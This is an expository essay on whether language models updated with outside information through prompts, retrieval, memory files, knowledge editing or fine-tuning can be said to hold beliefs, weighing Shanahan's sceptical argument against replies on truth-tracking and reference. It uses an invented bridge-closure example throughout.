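# Whether a language model updated with outside information acquires beliefs

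## How outside information reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies have built around such models. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing, and it gains no new facts on its own after training ends. Developers and users therefore supply newer facts by typing them in, connecting the model to a search engine, giving it files of saved notes, or changing the trained network. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree on whether a model can come to believe a fact supplied in these ways. Some hold that it can, in a sense close to the ordinary one. Others hold that the model merely contains text, as a notebook does, and that only the people who read the text believe anything. The dispute is sharper for these models than for a person because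 the models learned language mainly from writing, without dealing with the things the writing describes.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given any sequence, it computes a probability for each token that could follow:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = f_W(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the context, which is all the text the model has as input when it answers. $W$ is the weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that determine how the network turns its input into an output. During training, a procedure goes through the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. $W$ is fixed after training. To produce a sentence, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end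 of the context and runs the network again.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives three openings for a model to complete. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" yields Neil Armstrong, a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring yields the Shire, and "Twinkle twinkle" yields "little star". A human reader would recognize these as history, fiction and nursery rhyme, but the model's task is the same each time. Shanahan accepts that a model "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but thinks it a mistake to go further for the trained network alone. That conclusion can be doubted even if the description of the task is right, because a network might use different internal means to complete a fact and a rhyme, which experiments could test.

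Most models in use have had further training in which people rate their answers. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician whom half the public adores and half detests. Before this training, a model asked to complete a sentence about him might be equally likely to produce praise or an insult. Afterwards, it produces something like "a well-known politician". According to Shanahan, the model still predicts tokens, but is now more likely to produce words that raters approve of.

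Because the weights stop changing, every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and a context limit of one million tokens, enough for several long books. The context can therefore hold plenty of news that is missing from the weights.

### The bare model and the system around it

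The formula above describes the bare model, which does nothing until somebody runs it. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the minimum that a chatbot needs in addition. An inner loop draws tokens repeatedly until a reply is complete, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. In ordinary prose, an answer often isn't the most likely continuation of a question, so the software also has to make it one. In the simplest method, described in Shanahan's earlier paper, the software places the user's question below hidden text that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample questions with answers.

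Commercial products still put hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's words, though it has grown much longer. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that reproduces the English instructions for one chat product, includes a slot where the software inserts the current date. The instructions give the model's cutoff as the end of January 2026. They tell it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today, and neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it cannot check. A bare model has no clock, so words like "last Monday" refer to a particular day only if something in the context fixes the date.

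People use "language model" for both the bare network and the whole product, which causes much confusion. In this report, "system" means the bare network together with whatever surrounds it in use, such as chat software, search, memory files or sensors. A system may have a property that its bare network lacks. For example, the network inside ChatGPT can't report this morning's news without search results, but ChatGPT can report it because its software supplies them.

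### Five routes for one fact

An invented town, Tarnwick, has a single bridge, which the council closed on 30 November 2026. A model with a cutoff that June has nothing about the closure in its weights, though they may hold traces of older material, such as a guidebook entry or a timetable for a bus that crosses the river. Under the formula, the news could enter through either the context or the weights. Typed messages, search results and saved notes enter the context, while knowledge editing and fine-tuning change the weights.

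The simplest way to give a language model outside information is to type it into the model's context. For example, a user might mention that a bridge closed last Monday, or the operator of a route-planning service might add that sentence to the system prompt. This changes the network's input, and therefore its activity, but not its weights. The information is available to the model as long as the sentence stays in the context, which usually means one conversation, although an operator can include it in every new conversation for months.

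The model's only information about a source is what the text itself includes. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a weblog, quotes an example from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic wrote a short notice giving the dates and a link to its statement. The notice adds that Claude knows of the events "only from this notice" and should look for newer information where it can search. This is unusually careful testimony. Someone typing about a bridge will rarely supply as much, and a label can be false. The Fable 5 instructions warn that users may add passages that claim to come from Anthropic. A message headed "Tarnwick Highways Office" gives the model a claim about the source that it cannot check by rereading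 the message.

In retrieval, the model outputs a search request, the surrounding software runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. Physically, this is the same kind of change as typing text into the context, and it lasts about as long. Of the five routes, retrieval keeps the best record of where the text came from. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for this function, *Web search tool*, each result includes its address, its title and the date the site was last updated, and the final answer includes citations. A new conversation has to search again, which is useful once the bridge reopens because the new search can find the newer page.

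Retrieval can fail before any page arrives, because a search runs only if the model starts one. The documentation describes a model that searches when a request concerns recent events or things that may have changed, and answers directly when it treats the matter as stable. "Is the Tarnwick bridge open?" looks like a question about something that may have changed. But the model could easily treat "How long does it take to drive from Tarnwick station to the hospital?" as a stable matter, and then the bridge's closure would never enter the context.

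A memory store keeps text between conversations. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of ordinary files. The model issues commands to create, read, edit or delete files, and the customer's application carries them out. When the model reads a file in a later conversation, the text comes back into the context. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, works similarly. Each session starts with a fresh context, and the software then loads the saved notes. Saving information this way physically changes a file on a disk, and the change lasts until a person or a later session of the model edits or deletes the file.

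Notes kept across conversations can go out of date, which is mostly not a problem within a single conversation. A week after it is written, a note that reads "closed last Monday" refers to the wrong Monday. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about memory in ChatGPT, shows a system with stale notes suggesting late-night food in Singapore to a user who had already flown home. OpenAI's remedy is a background process that revises notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A similar process could change "last Monday" to "30 November 2026", but it would not check whether the closure had ended, and the passing of a week is no evidence that it has. The revised Singapore note could also be wrong, because the user may have cancelled the trip.

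A note also contains only the information about its origin that its writer included. ChatGPT can show a user the past chats or files that contributed to an answer, though OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list may be incomplete. The page also says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Suppose a user heard from a friend that the bridge was closed, mentioned it in a chat, then learned that the friend was wrong and deleted the chat. The system may still have a note that the bridge is closed.

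Knowledge editing changes the network rather than the context. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model to place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. They treated part of one middle layer as a lookup table in which a subject's name retrieves its properties, and calculated a small change to the layer's weights so that "Space Needle" retrieved Paris. In the Tarnwick case, an editor would try to make the bridge's name retrieve "closed". The method represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which leaves no obvious place for the date or the council's reasons.

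An edit to a model's weights affects every conversation with that copy of the model and should last until someone changes the weights again, but in practice edits are less durable. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, describing edited facts as often unstable, with models failing to apply them more widely or returning to the old answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which edits held up less well when questions were worded naturally and when further edits followed. The calculation that Meng and colleagues use makes the new answer probable while keeping the model's general description of the subject steady, but no step adds information about who supplied the fact or why.

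Fine-tuning resumes training on new documents, in this case gathered or generated texts that mention the closure, such as council minutes and a bus company's apology to passengers. This may shift many weights slightly, whereas the edit made a targeted change in one layer. The result lasts until later training overwrites it, but the model may not produce the fact when it is needed. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that a model may recall what it learned from a new text only when the passage that preceded the fact in training is present again. A model that learned of the closure from council minutes might state it when continuing those minutes but omit it when a taxi passenger asks.

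A language model mostly can't say where it read something that is now in its weights, unless developers train it to. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), by its own account the first study of the question, needed a special training method to get reasonable results. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a harder and more realistic collection of documents, including fictional ones written after the model's original training, which makes them a fair stand-in for news. The researchers attached titles to the documents, trained a model with seven billion weights on them, taught it to cite titles, and asked it questions. Only 2.4% of its citations for the fictional documents named the right source. Purpose-built training, with generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles in both directions, raised this to 24.4%.

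In that study, when the researchers simply repeated the documents more often, the model could name the title of a complete document 74.6% of the time. Given a question and its own answer, it named the right title only 6.0% of the time. It had learned to match titles to whole documents but had hardly connected them to the facts inside. Size alone did not solve this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for accuracy on questions about scientific papers but 0.0 for the precision of its citations. The comparison disadvantages GPT-4.1, however, because the researchers could not restrict its output to valid titles as they did for the smaller models.

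The route also affects what could hold the belief. If news of the closure came in through the context, the bare model is unchanged after the conversation ends, so only the whole system, including its memory files, could still believe in the closure. After an edit or fine-tuning, the bare model carries the change into every conversation, whatever software surrounds it.

### Repeating the fact and acting on it

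Suppose that after one of these updates, a model is asked whether the Tarnwick bridge is open and answers that it closed on Monday. A posted notice could provide the same information. Now suppose the model also has to plan an ambulance's route to a hospital across the river, and it chooses the next crossing although nobody has mentioned the bridge. Shown the spring bus timetable, it points out that the service over the bridge can't be running. When the council announces that the bridge has reopened, the model withdraws its claim and returns to the shorter route. People look for this sort of behaviour when they credit one another with a belief. The question is whether a model that shows some or all of it has a belief too.

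Engineers who update models already test for part of this. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets three requirements for a successful edit. The model should give the new answer to a direct question, answer rewordings and questions that logically depend on the fact consistently with the change, and keep its answers on unrelated matters the same. The ambulance case falls under the requirement about dependent questions. None of the requirements covers withdrawing the claim when the bridge reopens, because all three concern the model before any new evidence comes in.

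Here, a belief is a state of taking something to be true. It guides what a person infers and does, often without the person putting it into words, and it changes in response to evidence. For example, a driver who believes a bridge is shut turns off early, but stops believing it if she sees traffic crossing. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is essential to belief.

Grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about. When a Tarnwick resident says "bridge," the word connects to a structure the resident has walked over and can go and see. If the words of a model trained on text have such a connection, it runs through the people who wrote the text. Shanahan calls this kind of grounding indirect and parasitic, while other theories allow that a connection through other speakers may be enough.

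Whether the model's internal state is about the bridge is therefore a separate question from whether the model takes it to be true that the bridge is closed. A resident who hears a rumour of the closure and doubts it has a thought about the bridge but does not believe that it is closed. Conversely, a route planner can treat "Tarnwick bridge: closed" as settled in every calculation, though a sceptic may say that its symbols connect only to other symbols and so are not about the bridge. A sensible detour does not prove that a model takes the closure to be true, since it might plan the same detour for a novel in which the bridge is shut.

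Whether the model takes the bridge closure to be true is a separate question from whether its states are connected to the bridge itself, and the two need different evidence. If the model refuses to drop the closure when a user bluffs, but drops it when the council posts a notice, that is some evidence that it took the closure to be true. Someone who doubts the connection to the bridge can accept all of this evidence. A riverbank camera that feeds the system live pictures would strengthen that connection, but it would not show that the model believes the pictures over the old timetable.

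## The argument that looking things up is not enough for belief

A chatbot searches for the Tarnwick bridge, finds the council's notice and tells its user that the bridge is closed. Most people would casually say that the chatbot now thinks the bridge is closed. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argued in a December 2022 article that such talk is harmless as shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but misleading if people mean it literally. He published a revised version in February 2024 and a short clarification that November, and his view of systems that look things up grew milder over that period.

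### The argument in steps

Shanahan starts from two short conversations. Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice puts the question to BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might well remark that both of them knew. According to Shanahan, only Bob did, strictly speaking. He does not number his premises, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

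1. Nothing counts as a belief about the world people share unless its holder can update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare model only predicts which words follow which. It has no access to an outside reality against which to measure its words, and no other outside test of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
3. So a bare model has no beliefs about the world.
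4. Chat software turns the model into a system that does something, but swapping text with a user does not make the system's words answerable to the world.
5. Search software gives the system some access to the world. The bare model inside it still only predicts words.
6. When a person looks something up, the change in her depends on the life she shares with other speakers in one world. The system has no such life.
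7. So a system that looks things up does not have beliefs in the full sense of the word.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that belief in the full sense requires a shared life of this kind. Most of what is doubtful in the argument is in this assumption.

The requirement about updating is easier to accept. Shanahan means a general capacity, which need not be at work in every belief. Someone who will never give up his theory about the Moon landings still has beliefs, because he can change his mind about other things, such as bus times. Shanahan supports the requirement only briefly, calling such updating an essential part of telling truth from falsehood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarises a fuller argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that anyone who believes something ought to revise it when strong counter-evidence turns up,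 and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, so a thing that can't revise its states has no beliefs. It remains unclear how good the revising has to be to count as updating "appropriately".

Shanahan argues that a bare model only predicts, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. A child can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that the child could know. Shanahan is right that these are two kinds of knowledge. But Bob has both, since he could finish the sentence about Rwanda and also knows the geography. So showing that a model has the first kind doesn't show that it lacks the second.

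### Encyclopedias and raters

Shanahan accepts that a bare model stores knowledge about Burundi in the sense that an encyclopedia does. He even grants that models encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech, and he thinks the same is true of the bare model.

The comparison to a book fits a file of weights sitting on a disk, since neither does anything with the information it contains. It fits less well once the model is running. If somebody pastes a note about the Tarnwick closure into a guidebook, the bus timetable on the next page stays the same. If somebody gives the same note to a running model, its answer about the bus may change too, though only testing would show whether it does.

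Unlike a printed encyclopedia, Wikipedia also keeps up with the world fairly well, because a volunteer corrects the article when the bridge reopens. This helps Shanahan's argument, since nobody credits the website with changing its mind when the volunteer did the checking and deciding. Knowledge editing puts a bare model in much the same position. An engineer decides that the stored fact is wrong and calculates a change to the weights. The network ends up with the right answer, but it was the engineer who responded to the evidence.

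Shanahan thinks the further training that commercial models get from human ratings makes little difference to whether a model judges or only predicts. First, he argues that a model trained on ratings is equivalent to one trained on a larger body of text, with enough of the raters' own writing added to outweigh the answers they dislike. Second, he imagines developers skipping the ordinary corpus and training a network on ratings from the start, with an enormous number of raters and an enormous amount of time. The network's first outputs are random strings. The raters reward the occasional "he said" or "the cat", then phrases, and eventually whole sentences, until the network can do roughly what an ordinary model does. He concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it.

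That may be too hasty for factual matters. A rater who marks down "the Tarnwick bridge is open" may have checked, and Shanahan agrees that such training can improve factual accuracy. The state of the bridge then affects the model's weights, though through a person who looked, as with the Wikipedia volunteer. Shanahan also describes a kind of fine-tuning for which he thinks talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic". The system uses its language model to propose claims about a picture, checks them against the picture, possibly with a person's help, and then retrains the model not to make the claims that proved false. Both kinds of training make false sentences less likely, but in the second the correction starts with the system's own check.

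### A system that consults Wikipedia

Shanahan considers the objection that a language model could be seen as updating in the light of evidence if it were part of a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia or another trustworthy site and edited the model's weights to keep its predictions accurate. He has in mind the editing method that made a model predict that the Space Needle is in Paris.

Shanahan's first answer is that talk of belief becomes more tempting only for the model and the software together, because the language model is still a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before. This seems right for retrieval, which leaves the network unchanged, but it has an odd consequence when the weights are edited. If a technician copied the corrected network out of the system, the copy would give all the same answers about the bridge, but nothing in it could correct them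 next time. By his first premise, the copy believes nothing, whatever it answers. This is less strange than it sounds, since a stopped clock that somebody has just set by hand also shows the right time without keeping time.

The second answer is that when Alice confirmed on Wikipedia that Burundi was south of Rwanda, more happened in her than an update to a model of word sequences. The change reflected her nature as an animal that uses language and shares a world with other speakers.

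That is surely true of Alice, but Shanahan has just moved the question to the whole system, and here he compares the whole of Alice with only the part of the system that predicts words. If the system plans ambulance routes, reading the council's notice changes where it sends ambulances as well as what it is likely to say next. A fair comparison would include everything that changes in Alice and everything that changes in the system. More would probably still change in Alice, but how much more would depend on the system.

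In the 2024 version, Shanahan added a paragraph between the preprint's two answers. He now grants that consulting outside sources gives a system "a form of access to an external reality" against which its statements can be checked. This makes the word "belief" "a little less misleading", because one could expect such a system to look for evidence for what it asserts and to change its mind accordingly. Since he concedes that looking things up counts for something, the argument can show at most that belief also requires something else.

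### Going to see whether the pot is full

Shanahan explained in November 2024 that "Language models do not literally have beliefs" is short for a weaker claim, that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. He was correcting several readers who took him to mean that chatbots are nothing but word predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. His claim is about how to use the word rather than what belief really is, and it follows the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who approached philosophical puzzles by looking at how people use words.

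Shanahan gives the example of one person asking another whether a pot is full of water. The other person walks over, looks in and reports back, which a simple chatbot can't do. For Shanahan, the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, where somebody finds something out and then speaks or acts differently. A bare model is far from this because it is wholly passive. A chatbot is a little closer because it at least behaves. Image input brings a system closer still, followed by the ability to fetch web pages or run programs, and then a body with a camera and limbs. In a 2023 summary, Shanahan had already allowed that enough progress of this kind might eventually make the caveats unnecessary.

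The body may be virtual, such as an avatar in a game-like world. An avatar that crosses a simulated kitchen to look into a simulated pot never touches anything physical, so its pattern of looking, finding out and adjusting must be what brings it close to the ordinary use of "belief". A web search has that pattern too. The remaining difference is that the council's web page is somebody's report. If the clerk forgot to update it, a second search returns the same mistake, whereas a Tarnwick resident can walk down to the river and look. Even this difference is a matter of degree, since the bus company's page might expose the error.

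The clarification softens the conclusion of the numbered argument to the claim that the word "belief" needs caveats here, and fewer of them as systems gain senses and the ability to act. But in both versions of the article, Shanahan also made a stronger claim, that the mechanisms inside a bare model, "whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts. This is a claim about networks, so it could be false however carefully we use the word "belief".

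### Tracking the truth in order to predict

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also attack this claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They describe an investor who cares only about her returns. That doesn't mean she has no beliefs, since she needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, a language model's training rewards good prediction, and keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the next word in a physics textbook is easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

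A little probability shows how this could work. Levinstein and Herrmann mention a person who predicts coin tosses by first estimating the hidden bias of the coin. The bridge can play the part of the coin. Let $w$ be the next word of a document and $c$ the text so far:

$$P(w \mid c) = P(w \mid \text{closed}, c)\,P(\text{closed} \mid c) + P(w \mid \text{open}, c)\,P(\text{open} \mid c)$$

Suppose a bus company's notice so far reads "Passengers for the hospital should", and the next word is "change" with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.1 if it is open. A predictor that puts the chance of closure at 0.9 gives "change" a probability of 0.73, while one that puts it at 0.2 gives 0.24. A good estimate of whether the bridge is closed therefore improves the prediction, and it would also improve predictions in every other document about crossing the river.

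But the equation is a law of probability, so it holds however the network arrives at its numbers. A network might produce 0.73 from resemblances among bus notices without estimating anything about a bridge. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether a network makes such estimates. They argue that we need experiments to find out which hidden quantities a model uses, and conceptual work to decide when such a quantity is the kind of thing that can be true or false.

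Prediction also rewards tracking what the writer takes to be the case, which isn't the truth in a rumour, an old guidebook or a novel. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that the pressure towards true belief is weak in some settings. They cite evolutionary models in which misjudging a situation is an advantage, and others in which a creature does better by not learning about its surroundings at all. They therefore conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

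Taken narrowly, the reply succeeds, because the goal of predicting words doesn't rule out becoming sensitive to truth in pursuing it. But Shanahan had already considered that training might produce mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answered that whatever has emerged, the model still can't check its words against anything outside itself. Once a network's weights have stopped changing, being wrong has no effect on it comparable to the investor's loss of money when she is wrong about a company.

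In a note in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), the journal version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann quote the requirement that a believer be able to update. They comment, "This strikes us as false", but don't explain why. They then argue that models could meet the requirement anyway. During training, the weights change in response to errors. After training, a model can still learn from its context, although the effect is gone by the next conversation.

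Neither training nor learning from context is quite the kind of updating Shanahan asked for. Training corrects a model against the next word of a document, whether or not the document is true. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example of learning from context, a model sees the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before a question about Marie Curie's. Such examples often improve a model's answers, but mostly by showing it what kind of answer the user wants, and these two give it no evidence about Curie. A council notice that the bridge is closed makes a better case, because a model that reroutes the ambulance after reading it has responded to evidence about the bridge. It matters little that the change is short-lived. A woman with severe amnesia who hears of the closure and takes another road believes that the bridge is closed, even if she has forgotten by the evening.

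Goldstein and Levinstein also use philosophers' distinction between occurrent beliefs, which are active in a person's mind now, and dispositional ones, which she has even when asleep. In a model, the activity caused by the present context could amount to an occurrent belief that responds to evidence, while the weights hold fixed dispositions that don't. A retrieved notice might then produce a belief about the bridge that lasts for the conversation. An edit to the weights would produce a disposition that guides answers for much longer, but that nothing the model reads can change.

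### Beliefs that come from reading alone

Alice has presumably never visited the border between Rwanda and Burundi. She read about it, and most people form their beliefs about history, distant stars and foreign towns the same way. Shanahan's list of the ways people check a claim includes their own eyes and ears, but also Google, Wikipedia, books and people who know the subject. If Alice can acquire a belief about Burundi by reading a page, then a lack of direct contact with Burundi can't be the reason the system doesn't acquire one.

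Shanahan doesn't address this objection directly, but his opening pages suggest a reply. Children learn language among other people in a shared world, and adults build on this when they write a letter or give a lecture. Alice therefore reads "south" as someone who has walked south, and "country" as someone who lives in one and may have visited others. The page adds one fact to her broad experience of the world, which the system lacks.

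This answer explains well how the same page could do more for Alice than for a chatbot, but it rules out objecting to looking things up as such, since Alice did that too. The objection must instead be to what the system lacked before it searched. It is hard to say how much someone must have done before reading the page. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a human being whose life consists entirely of actions in text, and they see no barrier to such a person having beliefs. But people who imagine this person probably assume a body and a childhood without noticing, so the example doesn't settle whether a system that never had either can have beliefs.

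Alice's case also involves judging a source, which has little to do with having a body. She went to check because Bob is often wrong. Readers who take someone's word for something can still doubt it, and they give a stranger's rumour less weight than an official notice. A system that adopted whatever the latest page said would lack this judgement even if it had a camera on every bridge. Conversely, even if a system weighed its sources carefully, it might still be unclear whether its word "bridge" refers to bridges. A note in *Still no lie detector for language models* also separates the worry about tracking the truth from the worry about linking words to things. Shanahan's phrase about inhabiting a shared world covers both, which makes his argument look more unified than it is.

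### Whether shared human nature is a reason

Shanahan argues that humans are the natural subjects of talk about belief because their expectations of one another rest on a mutual understanding that comes from their shared evolutionary history. A system built on a language model does not share that history. If he means this to show that the system has no beliefs, he does little more than restate that it isn't human, which is not in dispute. A word can also apply to things beyond those it was first used for. In *Write Up*, an account of an Oxford colloquium with Shanahan, Storrs-Fox reports that the commentator Rahul Santhanam pointed out that chess computers really do play chess, and suggested that a language model might likewise really know things.

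The appeal to shared human nature is better read as a reason for caution in inferring the other signs of belief from one. When Alice says that the Tarnwick bridge is closed, Bob can expect her to drive another way, warn a friend who is heading there, and feel foolish if the bridge turns out to be open. He can expect all this from one sentence because people are so alike. The same sentence from a chatbot supports far fewer predictions, since nobody knows in advance which of the other habits come with it. This reason weakens as people test for the other habits. Someone who still refused to use the word "belief" after the system had passed every test, purely because it isn't human, would be restating the conclusion. Shanahan doesn't go that far, since he thinks the caveats may one day become unnecessary.

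Shanahan is less clear about what a system would need to reach that point. He says of fine-tuning that the product matters more than the process. But part of his complaint about a 2022 household robot that used a language model is that the model had learned from text, and not by talking with people during shared activity. If a robot behaved around pots and people just as Alice does, his remark about fine-tuning would favour crediting it with beliefs, while his complaint about the robot would count against it. Storrs-Fox reports that the philosopher Anita Avramides pressed him on a related point at the colloquium, arguing that unless he specifies what these systems lack, nobody can judge whether a future one has it. Shanahan did name stability, which researchers can measure. Chatbots do not stick to what they affirm in the way that people do.

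### Which premises experiments can test

The claim that belief requires the ability to update is a proposal about what the word "belief" should cover, so no experiment can establish it. Whether people accept it will depend on what they think of cases like the copied network. Experiments can show whether a particular system has the ability, provided they keep testing after the first right answer. In tests on nine models, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that states with the same current answer and equal evidence behind them could respond differently to new evidence. The largest models were no closer than the smallest to what the evidence warranted. A system that correctly reports the closure today may be much too slow to stop reporting it when the bridge reopens, or may stop at the first rumour.

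Researchers can more directly test the claim that a bare model's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. They can look inside the network for a state that tracks truth, then alter it and see what happens. Whether a search gives a system access to the world is partly an engineering question. Researchers can check the system's records to see whether it started the search itself and whether its answer changed when the page changed.

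On the objection about shared life, experiments can at least test the suspicion that machines show some signs of belief without the others. Some results count against this suspicion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well, while weaker models were much less consistent. Shanahan should give this some weight, since he says the word "belief" has its home in predicting and explaining what creatures do. He has embodied creatures in mind, though, and every answer in the study was text. No result of this kind will persuade someone who insists that a life among people and things is part of what "belief" means. They would have to be shown that words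 learned from text can be about the world at all.

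## Whether a system trained on text can have thoughts about the world

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, apart from the meaning people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his main illustration, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, never to the things they stand for. Harnad had in mind programs that handle symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with those. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for vectors.

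The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the worry in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in that castaway's place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, summarise Bender and Koller as holding that meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. On this view, something that has never perceived the objects speakers talk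 about can't learn that relation.

The bear attack in the octopus thought experiment has become a poor test, since today's chatbots can readily give advice on fending off a bear with sticks. But even if the octopus had given excellent advice, we could still doubt whether its word "bear" referred to bears.

### Words that refer because of their history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin by comparing two cases. At a picnic, ants wandering through the sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. Luke's message would still be about Peano, and therefore false, even if he had only heard of Peano from a one-sentence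 article that made the same mistake. In that case he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believed about Peano would be true of Gödel instead.

Luke's word refers to Peano because other people used the name before Luke did, and their use goes back through a chain of speakers to Peano himself. This view is a form of externalism, because it makes reference depend on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. One of Putnam's examples is an ordinary speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. She relies on experts to say which trees those are.

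A model trained on the line that Luke read might output the same false sentence. Sceptics say that its "Peano" can't refer to anyone, because the model has only received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history of use, which can determine what they refer to even if the model has no access to the things themselves. They think reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They don't claim to have settled this.

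Belonging to a speech community may require the ability to draw ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". A model that learns connections between words should be able to do that. A requirement about intention is harder to meet. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that a speaker refers to whatever best fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that she needs an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which even a small child might have. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention.

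Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually becomes a competent user and writes things like "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. If they are right, knowing the world only through text does not prevent reference. However, Izzy is an easier case than a language model, because he plainly wants something and nobody doubts that he can intend to talk as others talk. The example is therefore a good answer to the objection that language models lack contact with things, but it does not address the doubt about whether they can have that intention.

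On this view, it should make little difference how a fact about the Tarnwick bridge reached the model. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only training, but a retrieved notice has the same kind of history as a training document, since somebody at the council wrote the bridge's name to talk about the bridge. If two towns shared the name Tarnwick, a model trained on documents about both would inherit two histories, and there might be no fact about which bridge its words referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that training on text from many communities could produce such indeterminacy. Retrieval might avoid it, because a notice from one council would trace back to only one bridge.

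Words can refer without anybody having a thought. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page was copied by accident after blowing into a broken copier. A photocopied notice about the Tarnwick bridge is likewise about the bridge, though no one supposes that the copier is thinking about it. To find out whether a model differs from a copier in this respect, we have to consider what happens inside the model.

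### Internal states with the job of carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a network's internal state be about something. Harnad's solution was to link a system's symbols to records of its senses, so that "bridge" would connect to something like a picture of a bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the picture is another representation, which still needs a connection to bridges. Attaching a database to a model fails too, because its entries need the same kind of connection. They call this connection to the world "referential grounding". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant notion but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

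Drawing on mainstream theories of how brain states come to be about things, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and some process must have kept the state because it carried that information. The first condition isn't enough on its own, because every effect carries information about its cause, and because a representation, unlike smoke, can be mistaken. The second condition explains how a state can be mistaken. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in what an animal sees, and in an optical illusion called Kanizsa's triangle they respond where there is no edge. This counts as an error only because the cells have the function of detecting edges, which they have because evolution kept them for doing so, much as it kept hearts for pumping blood.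 Learning can give a state a function in a similar way within a single life.

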